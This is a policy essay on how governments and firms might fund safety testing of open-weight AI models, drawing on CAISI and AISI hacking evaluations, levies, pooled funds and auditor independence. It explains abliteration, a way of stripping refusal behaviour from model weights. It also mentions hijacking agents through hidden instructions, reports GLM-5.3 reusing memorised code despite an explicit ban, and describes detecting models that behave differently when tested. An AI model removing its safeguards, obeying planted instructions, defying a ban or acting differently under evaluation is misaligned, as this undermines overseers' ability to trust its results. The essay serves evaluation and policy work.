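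The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from a given use. A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers needn't pay Z.ai, so Z.ai has little commercial reason to find out whether the model is safe on a ward. This strengthens the case for public money, because the developer gains less from testing than it would if every user were a customer. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's scores on coding tests, but CAISI notes that it reported none for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take control of an AI agent. Z.ai may have run such tests privately.

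Users can alter an open-weight model after evaluators have tested it. One common technique, "abliteration", compares a model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it accepts, then removes the pattern associated with refusing. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks. CAISI tested only unaltered versions of GLM-5.2, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

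A developer has little reason to test copies that strangers have altered, which adds something to the case for public money. But it mostly changes what the money should buy, because a funder needs repeated tests, including tests of altered copies, more than it needs a single thorough test of the official version. The computing needn't cost much. At AISI's estimate of $46 a run, ten runs of "The Last Ones" on each of 50 altered copies of GLM-5.2 would cost $23,000. Specialists' time and servers for copies that no company hosts would add to that. Testers could also make their own abliterated copy and treat it as the worst case.

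Finally, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. If a test shows that a closed model is dangerous, its developer can add a safeguard or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, a warning after release mainly helps the people who have to defend against the model. An earlier example gave such a warning a 40% chance of preventing a £1bn loss, if somebody acted on it. If a warning before release had an 80% chance, because the developer could still fix the model or hold it back, the reduction in risk would double from 0.08 to 0.16 percentage points, and the expected benefit from £0.8m to £1.6m.

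Irreversibility is therefore a good argument for funding tests before a model's weights are released, but not for funding tests in general. At that stage, testers depend on the developer. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, but ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights. No grant panel could have funded a project in the eleven days before the planned release, so a government that wants to test models in such a short period needs testers on its staff or on standing contracts, with tests ready to run.

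Testing a model after its release can still lead to useful action. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with Firefox in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A browser maker can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### Who earns money from open-weight models

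A developer can give its model away and still be a commercial company. Z.ai, for example, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had a market value of about $65bn by July. According to CAISI, its revenue was $105m in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022. Project A's £2m would be between 2% and 3% of that 2025 revenue.

Moonshot runs a popular AI assistant, also called Kimi. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, sells access to its models at very low prices. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time, and put the average cost at $0.28 with DeepSeek's model and $12.50 with Anthropic's. Alibaba, Google and OpenAI have also published the weights of some models, and all three have much larger businesses. Alibaba sells access to other models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, without publishing their weights. Its free models may therefore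 work partly as advertising.

Because these companies could afford to test their models, Z.ai's missing safeguard results suggest that a lack of money isn't the main obstacle and that a grant to the developer would be a poor remedy.

Cloud hosts such as Together and Fireworks, which run open-weight models on their own servers and charge for access, could also provide funding. A host may want to reassure business customers, and it can monitor its users or refuse to offer a model that fails a test. However, a published test helps every host that offers the same model, so each can wait for the others to pay. Even if they all contributed, Project A would cost more than the £1.2m it is worth to firms.

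That result depends on the invented £1.2m. If hosts and large users would gain more than £2m, they could fund the suite themselves through a levy, as growers perhaps could for pesticide studies. A 1% levy on £200m of annual sales would be enough. Officials should therefore ask what hosts earn from open-weight models before concluding that nobody can pay.

Large users that rely on open-weight models in an emergency also have a clear interest in having them tested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But the same article reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks doesn't yet cover open ones, so American policy adds little to the demand for testing.

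Security companies already do some of this evaluation work. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that one of them, Irregular, tested the published version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

Irregular also found a problem that could affect Project A. It asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, so it could partly compare versions instead of finding the flaw from scratch. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though Irregular had explicitly banned it from doing so. A suite built from familiar public code would therefore overstate how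 well a model can find flaws in code it has never seen.

The Israeli company A Security avoided this by generating new web applications, each with 14 planted weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86% per run. Both did at least as well as five closed models from American companies. Memorization can't explain these results, but A Security ran each model only three times, as part of its own attack system.

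Private testers have their own reasons for choosing what to test. A Security was choosing a model for its product, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Part of Anthropic's evidence comes from an internal benchmark that outsiders can't rerun. A public funder can add the most by paying for tests that anyone can repeat and for tests of harms that matter less to the security industry.

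### What governments have tested

CAISI has evaluated Chinese open-weight models since at least 2025, when it examined several from DeepSeek and concluded that they trailed American models in performance, cost and security. The finding on cost looks outdated given AISI's figures for DeepSeek V4-Pro a year later. In April 2026, CAISI also tested V4-Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best models.

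These evaluations provide a check on developers' claims. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4-Pro did worse in CAISI's tests than DeepSeek's technical report suggested. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that Z.ai couldn't have trained on.

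CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 combines nine tests of ability with separate tests of safeguards. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack from a known flaw. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

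CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and compares Chinese products with American ones, so a sceptical reader might want a second opinion. AISI's July 2026 study provides one for hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which covered four levels of difficulty. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests had put open models 6 to 10 months behind closed ones through most of 2025.

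Only 8 of the study's 70 tasks were at expert level, and AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The networks also had no human defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. When a model got stuck partway through an attack, AISI couldn't tell from the results whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

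Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in the joint assessment. In "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on this second test.

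A former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. But the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. A grant agreement can prevent such delays by setting a publication date before anyone knows the results.

### The lag and the useful life of a test

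The lag between closed and open-weight models affects how long a funded test stays useful. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day $t$, it takes the best open-weight model and looks for the latest earlier day $s$ on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better:

$$g(t)=t-\max\{s\le t:\Pr(E^{\text{open}}_t>E^{\text{best}}_s)\ge 0.05\}$$

Here $g(t)$ is the lag, $E^{\text{open}}_t$ is the index score of the best open-weight model available on day $t$, and $E^{\text{best}}_s$ is the score of the best model available on day $s$. The probability comes from repeatedly resampling the benchmark results. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year.

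The 5% threshold is generous, since an open-weight model counts as having caught up even if it scores higher in only one resample in 20. If its central estimate had to be higher, the lag would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also thinks the true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers don't always release their best models.

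| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

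The estimates differ partly because they cover different abilities and models, so they don't establish whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI warned in July that its result couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown in April. On the Chrome test, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within about four months. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3, so a single benchmark isn't a reliable measure.

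For a test of ability, a simple formula links the lag to the time the test stays useful:

$$\text{useful life}=h+\ell-b$$

Here $\ell$ is the lag, $b$ is the time it takes to build the test, and $h$ is the time from the start of the project until the best closed models can solve the test. Suppose Project A uses tasks that today's best closed models can only just solve, so $h$ is zero. If the test takes five months to build and the lag is four to seven months, open-weight models will solve it between one month before publication and two months after.

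That is far too short for Project A's test suite to cover its £2m cost. If the £6m of benefit comes evenly from 18 months of use, the suite is worth about £333,000 a month and needs six months to break even. To reach six months, its makers would have to write tasks that closed models can't solve for another four to seven months. To get the full 18 months of use, they would need tasks that closed models can't solve for 16 to 19 months. That looks very optimistic for hacking tests, given how quickly models have solved AISI's networks.

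A funder can benefit from the lag between closed and open-weight models. Project A's makers could try draft tasks on closed models to see roughly what open-weight models will manage in about half a year, and drop any tasks that are already too easy. Tests of tendencies, such as whether a model misleads its users, may stay useful longer, because more capable models aren't necessarily more honest.

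### Ten countries and one test suite

Anyone in the world could download Project A's tests, but the Green Book counts only benefits to UK residents. Suppose ten equal countries share the £6m of benefit, so that each gains £0.6m. What each should do depends on how many of them pay:

| Countries that share the cost | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2m | –£1.4m |
| 3 | £0.67m | –£0.07m |
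| 4 | £0.5m | £0.1m |
| 10 | £0.2m | £0.4m |

A British official who followed the rule would correctly refuse to pay the full £2m, because UK residents would get 30p of benefit per pound spent. The same official should agree to pay a tenth of the cost, because UK residents would then get £3 per pound. In either case, the project is worth three times its cost to the ten countries together.

Splitting the cost among all ten countries is the fairest arrangement but not the most stable. If one country pulls out, the other nine still gain by going ahead, so the one that left saves £0.2m and keeps its benefit. The remaining countries have the same incentive to leave until only four are left. If one of those four pulled out, the other three would lose money by going ahead and should cancel, so each of the four has a reason to stay. The other six countries would get the tests for free. A British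 official might reasonably agree to join such a group, although the UK would gain only £0.1m.

The countries could also exchange work instead of money. If each of ten countries built a £2m suite on a different harm, and each suite was worth £6m across all ten, every country would spend £2m and receive £6m in benefits (£0.6m from each suite). An official who appraised the British suite alone would reject it, because it would cost the UK £2m and return only £0.6m. The business case therefore has to cover the whole exchange and include evidence that the other countries would stop contributing if the UK did.

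Some of the arrangements for this already exist. According to the article in Just Security, the United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods. The joint test of Kimi K3 combined AISI's simulated network with the Chrome test, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had developed and published. But sharing methods doesn't commit anyone to sharing costs, which the Alignment Project's members did.

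*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) discusses an exception that the assumption of equal shares leaves out. The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for one that gains enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. If the United States received 40% of Project A's benefits, it would gain £2.4m and could sensibly pay the whole £2m. Other countries might then wait for it to do so.

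They also distinguish between global goods that depend on everyone's combined effort, on the weakest participant, and on the single best attempt. Project A is mostly of the last kind, because one good suite can serve every country and ten similar ones would waste money. Control over releases depends on the weakest participant, since a developer in one country can make a dangerous model available everywhere. Acting on a warning partly depends on the weakest participant too, because attackers can look for the hospitals and companies that ignored it. Money for building tests can therefore be concentrated in one place, but the benefit depends partly on countries with few people able to use the results.

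Blomquist and colleagues are cautious about the idea. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the developers and governments with the most power to prevent harm may feel less responsible for it. Companies might also spend less on safety research if they were expected to bear the costs and share the results. And research that improves safety can also improve capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols as work that can be kept separate from capabilities research, but not evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning. A suite of realistic hacking tasks could help developers train models to hack better, so a government might not want to share it with every country that would benefit.

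### Rewording the four tests

| Test | Does it fit? | What to ask about an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Market failure | Yes | Who would benefit without paying the developer or a host? |
| Market limitation | No | Could developers, hosts and large users repay the cost together? |
| Additionality | Yes, with a specific counterfactual | Would anyone else publish a test of this harm, on these versions, in time? |
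| Business case | Only after rewording | Is our share of the benefit larger than our share of the cost, and who will act on a bad result? |

Applicants who claim a market failure should base the claim on public goods or externalities, because a developer's power over access is a poor argument once the weights are public. It is a good argument in the days before release.

The market limitation test is unreliable here, as it is for other voluntary AI tests, because the result depends on whose sales the officials count. Project A still qualifies under the reworded question, but better evidence about what hosts would pay could change that.

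Additionality needs the most care with hacking tests, because many people already run them. The earlier ranking gave Project A a 10% chance of going ahead without a grant, with 40% as the pessimistic estimate. For a suite that covers only hacking, 40% now looks more realistic, which would cut A's additional worth from £2.7 to £1.8 per public pound. An official could reasonably keep the 10% if the suite instead tested whether altered models mislead their users, which none of the four tests of GLM-5.3 was designed to measure.

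## Applying the criteria when few firms are registered

Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and new laws are starting to put those companies on official lists. The length of such a list depends on thresholds that lawmakers set for other purposes. A list of four companies therefore doesn't show that testers have too few customers to survive without grants, or that the four are rich enough to pay for all the testing.

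### Who has to register

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the final text defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also has annual revenue above $500m. Only large frontier developers must register. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it.

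The statute, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires each large frontier developer to file a statement of its addresses, contacts and main owners, and to renew it at least every two years. Each must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A developer that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of the share it owes.

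The EU's AI Act applies more broadly than New York's law. The Act has no revenue threshold, and it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of New York's figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, would instead require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, starting in 2027.

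| Law or bill | Who registers or notifies | Threshold | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | More than $10^{26}$ operations and $500m in revenue | None yet; the duty to publish a list starts in January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | The Act provides for a list of models, which is not a count of firms |
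| California, AB 1405 | AI auditors | Carrying out an audit that the bill covers | None before enrolment opens |

Illinois may do more for testers than any of these registers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in early 2027, adds independent audits of developers' compliance, which developers will have to buy. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the version introduced in January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but sets no minimum. Even in Illinois, an audit of whether a developer follows its own safety rules might not involve any new test of a model.

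### A short list and a large market

New York's list will leave out many possible buyers of tests, including start-ups that have raised billions but sell little, cloud hosts, hospitals and insurers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that buying someone else's AI doesn't automatically make a business a developer. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and Epoch AI had identified over 30 above it by mid-2025. New York could therefore have four registrants while the EU had notifications from a dozen firms, with no difference in the demand for tests.

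The number of registered firms is almost useless for the market limitation test because it doesn't measure how much they spend on outside testing. Four registered firms would give outside testers $80m a year in sales if each spent $20m, but nothing if they all tested in-house.

The count is more informative about market power. A tester with four equal clients gets 25% of its fees from each, so it has a strong reason not to displease any of them. The UK Financial Reporting Council's ethical standard bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its fees. A testing firm that sold only to developers would need at least ten equal clients to stay within that limit, and there may not be ten developers to sell to.

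Additionality is easier to investigate in a small group because a funder can ask every possible payer what it would contribute and on what terms. The answers are still suspect, since each firm gains by appearing reluctant. If a project needs every firm to agree, small differences in reluctance matter a lot, and so does the number of firms. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, three would all agree 51% of the time, close to the even odds assumed earlier for Project C, while ten would all agree only 11% of the time.

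Having few registered firms weakens the financial part of the business case most. A public body that counts on matching money from three firms faces a budget shortfall if one of them changes its strategy, runs short of cash or dislikes the first results. Officials should treat each pledge as a separate risk and say in advance what they would cut if it is withdrawn.

### Three developers and one method

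Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit all their members, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice if someone doesn't contribute. For example, after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses this history to argue that AI developers should act before a disaster.

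Project C is the published method for detecting whether a model behaves differently when tested. It costs £1m and is worth £0.5m to each of three developers, the kind of small group Olson had in mind. The table shows what each paying developer gains without public money and with the £0.5m grant that C's researchers want.

| Developers that pay | Net gain to each payer without a grant | Net gain to each payer with a £0.5m grant |
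|---|---|---|
| 3 | £0.17m | £0.33m |
| 2 | £0 | £0.25m |
| 1 | –£0.5m | £0 |

The grant makes the project much less vulnerable to withdrawals. Two developers would still have a good reason to go ahead if the third withdrew, and even one could go ahead without a loss. But if only one remained, that company would provide half the money for a method of catching misbehaving models that would be used on its own models.

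The developers could protect themselves with a conditional pledge, in which each promises to pay only if all three do. Refusing would then mean losing the project, so each does better by signing. But if one refused, the other two might go ahead anyway, because they would break even. The pledge would be more credible if C cost £1.1m. Two developers would then lose £50,000 each by continuing alone, so the third could expect them to stop if it left.

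Unanimity also gives every developer a veto. One could demand to pay only £50,000, leaving the others to pay £475,000 each for something worth £500,000. They might accept, or spend months arguing about fairness.

### When a levy works better than a grant

A levy removes the option of withdrawing. If the law made the three developers split the cost of Project C, each would still gain, and taxpayers would save the £0.5m grant. In general, a levy leaves nobody worse off if it meets two conditions:

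$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i = C + K \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_i \le b_i \text{ for every firm } i$$

Here $t_i$ is what firm $i$ pays, $b_i$ is what the project is worth to it, $C$ is the cost of the research and $K$ is the cost of running the levy. Project C can meet both as long as $K$ is no more than £0.5m. Project A can't, because it costs more than it is worth to all firms together.

Equal shares don't work if some firms benefit much less than others. Suppose C were worth £0.9m, £0.4m and £0.2m to the three developers. An equal levy would make the third developer £133,000 worse off, while a levy of two-thirds of each firm's benefit would leave all three better off. Officials don't know those benefits, so they would have to base the levy on something they can check, such as revenue.

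New York's law says that developers pay "pro rata shares" without giving a formula in that section. The Department of Financial Services, which administers the law, has broad power to make rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same department already charges cryptocurrency firms. Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* describes a fee with two parts, which amounts to

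$$a_i = s_i + \frac{T-\sum_j s_j}{n}$$

where $s_i$ is the part based on firm $i$'s size, $T$ is the total cost of supervision and $n$ is the number of firms. New York budgeted $10.4m to implement the RAISE Act, as Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports. Suppose the state recovered all of it this way from four developers, with $6m based on size. Each would pay $1.1m of the remaining $4.4m. The smallest, with a tenth of the size-based charges, would pay $1.7m in all. If another developer left and its $1.2m of size-based costs disappeared with it, the smallest firm's bill would rise to about $2.07m, because three firms would now share the $4.4m.

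Revenue from this charge couldn't pay for Project C, because the statute limits the charge to the cost of administering the law. A research levy would need new legislation, which takes time. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the Act takes effect about 18 months later. Project A's tests were expected to stay useful for about that long. A levy therefore suits a continuing programme, and a grant is better for one urgent project.

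Additional worth per public pound can also overstate the advantage of a levy, because it ignores the £1m that developers pay. If running the levy cost the state £50,000, Project C's ratio would rise from 4 to 40, but the net value to society would be £2.95m, compared with £3m for a grant that cost nothing to run. The stronger reasons for a levy are that nobody can back out and that the main commercial beneficiaries pay.

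### Pooled funds

Firms can also set up a fund without waiting for a law, as the developers did with the AI Safety Fund. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, initially ran it, so the developers didn't give money directly to recipients they had chosen. But contributions are voluntary, and the fund has remained small.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that could grow out of a smaller scheme. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their annual capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. They calculated that a company spending $19bn to $100bn a year would contribute roughly $10m to $50m, which they compare to the audit fees of large American companies.

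Those figures are now low. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725bn of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At 0.05%, that would give the fund about $363m a year, or an average of $91m per company. The $363m is an upper bound, because total capital spending also pays for warehouses and data centres that serve other customers. If a quarter of the spending went on general-purpose AI, the fund would get about $91m a year in total.

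Capital spending is also a strange basis for the charge. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so the spending on data centres appears in the cloud companies' accounts. A fund that used those accounts could collect a large sum from Amazon and much less from the developers whose models most need testing. Spending on training, whether on owned or rented computers, would be a better basis, although outsiders would find it harder to verify.

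It is also unclear how much a fund could sensibly spend. The full $363m would pay for more than 100 projects the size of A every year, which is about the number of proposals the AI Safety Fund received in its latest round. A sudden increase in money could mostly raise the pay of a small number of specialists.

### A mutual insurer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favours a single specialised insurer that would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, meaning that its policyholders own it.

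The mutual would collect premiums from every developer and pay their claims, so it would gain from any research that reduced claims by more than it cost, whichever developer benefited. It would insure all three developers in Project C, so it could count their combined £1.5m benefit and pay the £1m cost from premiums. It could also charge less to members that tested thoroughly. US nuclear operators built a similar system after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, with a mutual insurer and a shared institute that inspects their plants.

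A mutual would still ignore losses it doesn't insure. Suppose it covered only the first £200m of a £1bn disaster. If Project A reduced the chance of that disaster by 0.08 percentage points, it would save society £0.8m on average but the mutual just £160,000. The mutual would rationally decline to pay for the project.

Insurance also works less well with few members. Ten thousand drivers can share the cost of one crash, but three developers can't easily share a £1bn loss, especially if all their models have the same flaw. Insured firms may also take less care because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout thinks a mutual is unlikely to form unless the law requires firms to insure, and that the law should rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the paper.

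### Quadratic matching

The rest of the alternatives leave somebody to choose the projects. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes letting developers' own contributions guide the choice. The government would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk, and use some of the revenue to match what developers give to safety projects. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl set out the matching rule in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019):

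$$F=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{c_i}\right)^2,\qquad M=F-\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is what contributor $i$ gives, $F$ is the total the project receives and $M$ is the public match. The rule rewards broad support. A project that receives £90,000 from one firm gets no match, but one that receives £30,000 from each of three firms gets a match of £180,000, for a total of £270,000.

The square roots are there for a reason. If $S$ is the sum of the roots, an extra pound from contributor $i$ adds $S/\sqrt{c_i}$ pounds to the project. The contributor keeps giving until the benefit from its last pound equals one pound:

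$$b_i'(F)\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{c_i}}=1,\quad\text{so}\quad \sqrt{c_i}=b_i'(F)\,S$$

where $b_i'(F)$ is what contributor $i$ gains from one more pound of funding. Adding this up over all the contributors gives $S=S\sum b_i'(F)$, and therefore $\sum b_i'(F)=1$. This is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount of a public good, reached without asking anyone what the good is worth to them.

For Project C, the rule works out as follows:

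| Developers that contribute | Each gives | Public match | Net gain to each contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £111,000 | £667,000 | £389,000 |
| 2 | £250,000 | £500,000 | £250,000 |
| 1 | £1m | £0 | –£500,000 |

One withdrawal no longer threatens the project, and a single developer can't use public money to steer it. But the sum in the formula covers only contributors. If only developers can contribute, the formula leaves out the £2.5m that C is worth to the public, and a test that might embarrass every developer would get no money. The derivation also assumes that a larger match doesn't increase the contributors' own bills, which is nearly true with thousands of donors. But if three developers' fees rose to cover the match, each would pay about a third of it and would therefore contribute less.

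Collusion is the best-known weakness. Suppose each of the three developers has £90,000 to spend and a favourite project that doesn't interest the others. If each supports only its own, nobody gets a match. If they agree to give £30,000 to all three projects, each project gets £270,000, and the public pays £540,000 for work that nobody else wanted. Fraud could draw an even larger match. A single developer posing as ten contributors giving £10,000 each would turn £100,000 into £1m.

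Registration helps with fraud, because New York's statement identifies the owners of privately held developers. It does nothing about collusion, which is easier in a small group. Trout recognises both dangers and calls for more experiments before anyone relies on the method.

### Assessors and the firms that pay them

Most of these arrangements are partly meant to stop a developer from paying its own examiner. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie add that researchers have found a systematic bias in management's favour in financial auditing.

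Studies disagree about whether consulting fees compromise auditors. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. Because companies normally hire and pay their own auditors, neither study could compare these auditors with ones hired and paid by someone else.

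*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment that made that comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the state's environmental regulator, working with the researchers, assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Later it also paid them more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

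This is the best evidence for pooled payment and separate selection, but the changes were made together, so nobody knows how much the payment method contributed. It is also hard to check a report that an AI model showed no sign of a dangerous ability, whereas an inspector can measure a chimney again. A fund for AI assessors would need its own way to recheck their work, perhaps by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing which assessors find it.

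Rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie also recommend, has a drawback. British listed companies must put their audit out to tender at least every ten years and change auditor after 20. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (2002), Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds found lower-quality accounts in an auditor's first two or three years with a client, and no decline in quality in long relationships. AI assessors also need time to learn a developer's systems. If only four groups can do the work, rotation could repeatedly replace an experienced assessor with a less experienced one. Rotating the lead evaluators while keeping some of the team might preserve more knowledge.

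Developers have promised to admit evaluators in 2026, but there is no settled practice for who pays them. Anthropic pays Accenture but not the non-profit groups in its planned pilots, and it is less clear who pays OpenAI's four assessors. New York's new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which will help review developers' safety frameworks, has $55m in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. If any donor is a developer on the state's register, the centre will need the same safeguards as a private assessor.

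Pooling contributions doesn't remove the largest contributor's influence. The managers of a voluntary fund will know that a developer supplying 40% of the money can threaten to leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy removes that threat. Having developers pay several years' contributions at the start would also remove it, and needs no legislation.

### Developers outside the register

The bill could require some foreign developers of open-weight models to register, so the objection that they would benefit for free while registrants paid is partly mistaken. A company headquartered outside New York isn't exempt, according to National Law Review. The bill's definition of "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy, which seems to cover publishing its weights. The revenue threshold also counts affiliates, so the developer of a free model at a company as large as Alibaba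 could have to register if the training run was big enough.

Smaller developers don't have to register. If Z.ai's revenue kept doubling every year, it would first exceed $500m in 2028, and Z.ai wouldn't have to register until 2029 because the threshold applies to the previous year's revenue. A host that only runs other companies' models doesn't count as a developer. Enforcement may also be weak. A penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year, which a large company could easily afford, and New York might struggle to collect it from a company with no assets in the United States.

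Whether this matters depends on the project. Suppose two unregistered developers also gained £500,000 each from Project C. The three registrants would still pay £333,000 each for something worth £500,000 to each of them. They could fairly complain that the other two benefit without paying, but cancelling the levy would leave each registrant £167,000 worse off. The charge would also have little effect on their competitive position, since it is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company New York would register.

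The objection is much stronger against a levy for Project A. Three registrants would pay £667,000 each, mostly to test competing models made by others. They would lose money even if they received all of the suite's value to firms. Taxpayers have a better reason to pay for A, since most of its benefit goes to the public.
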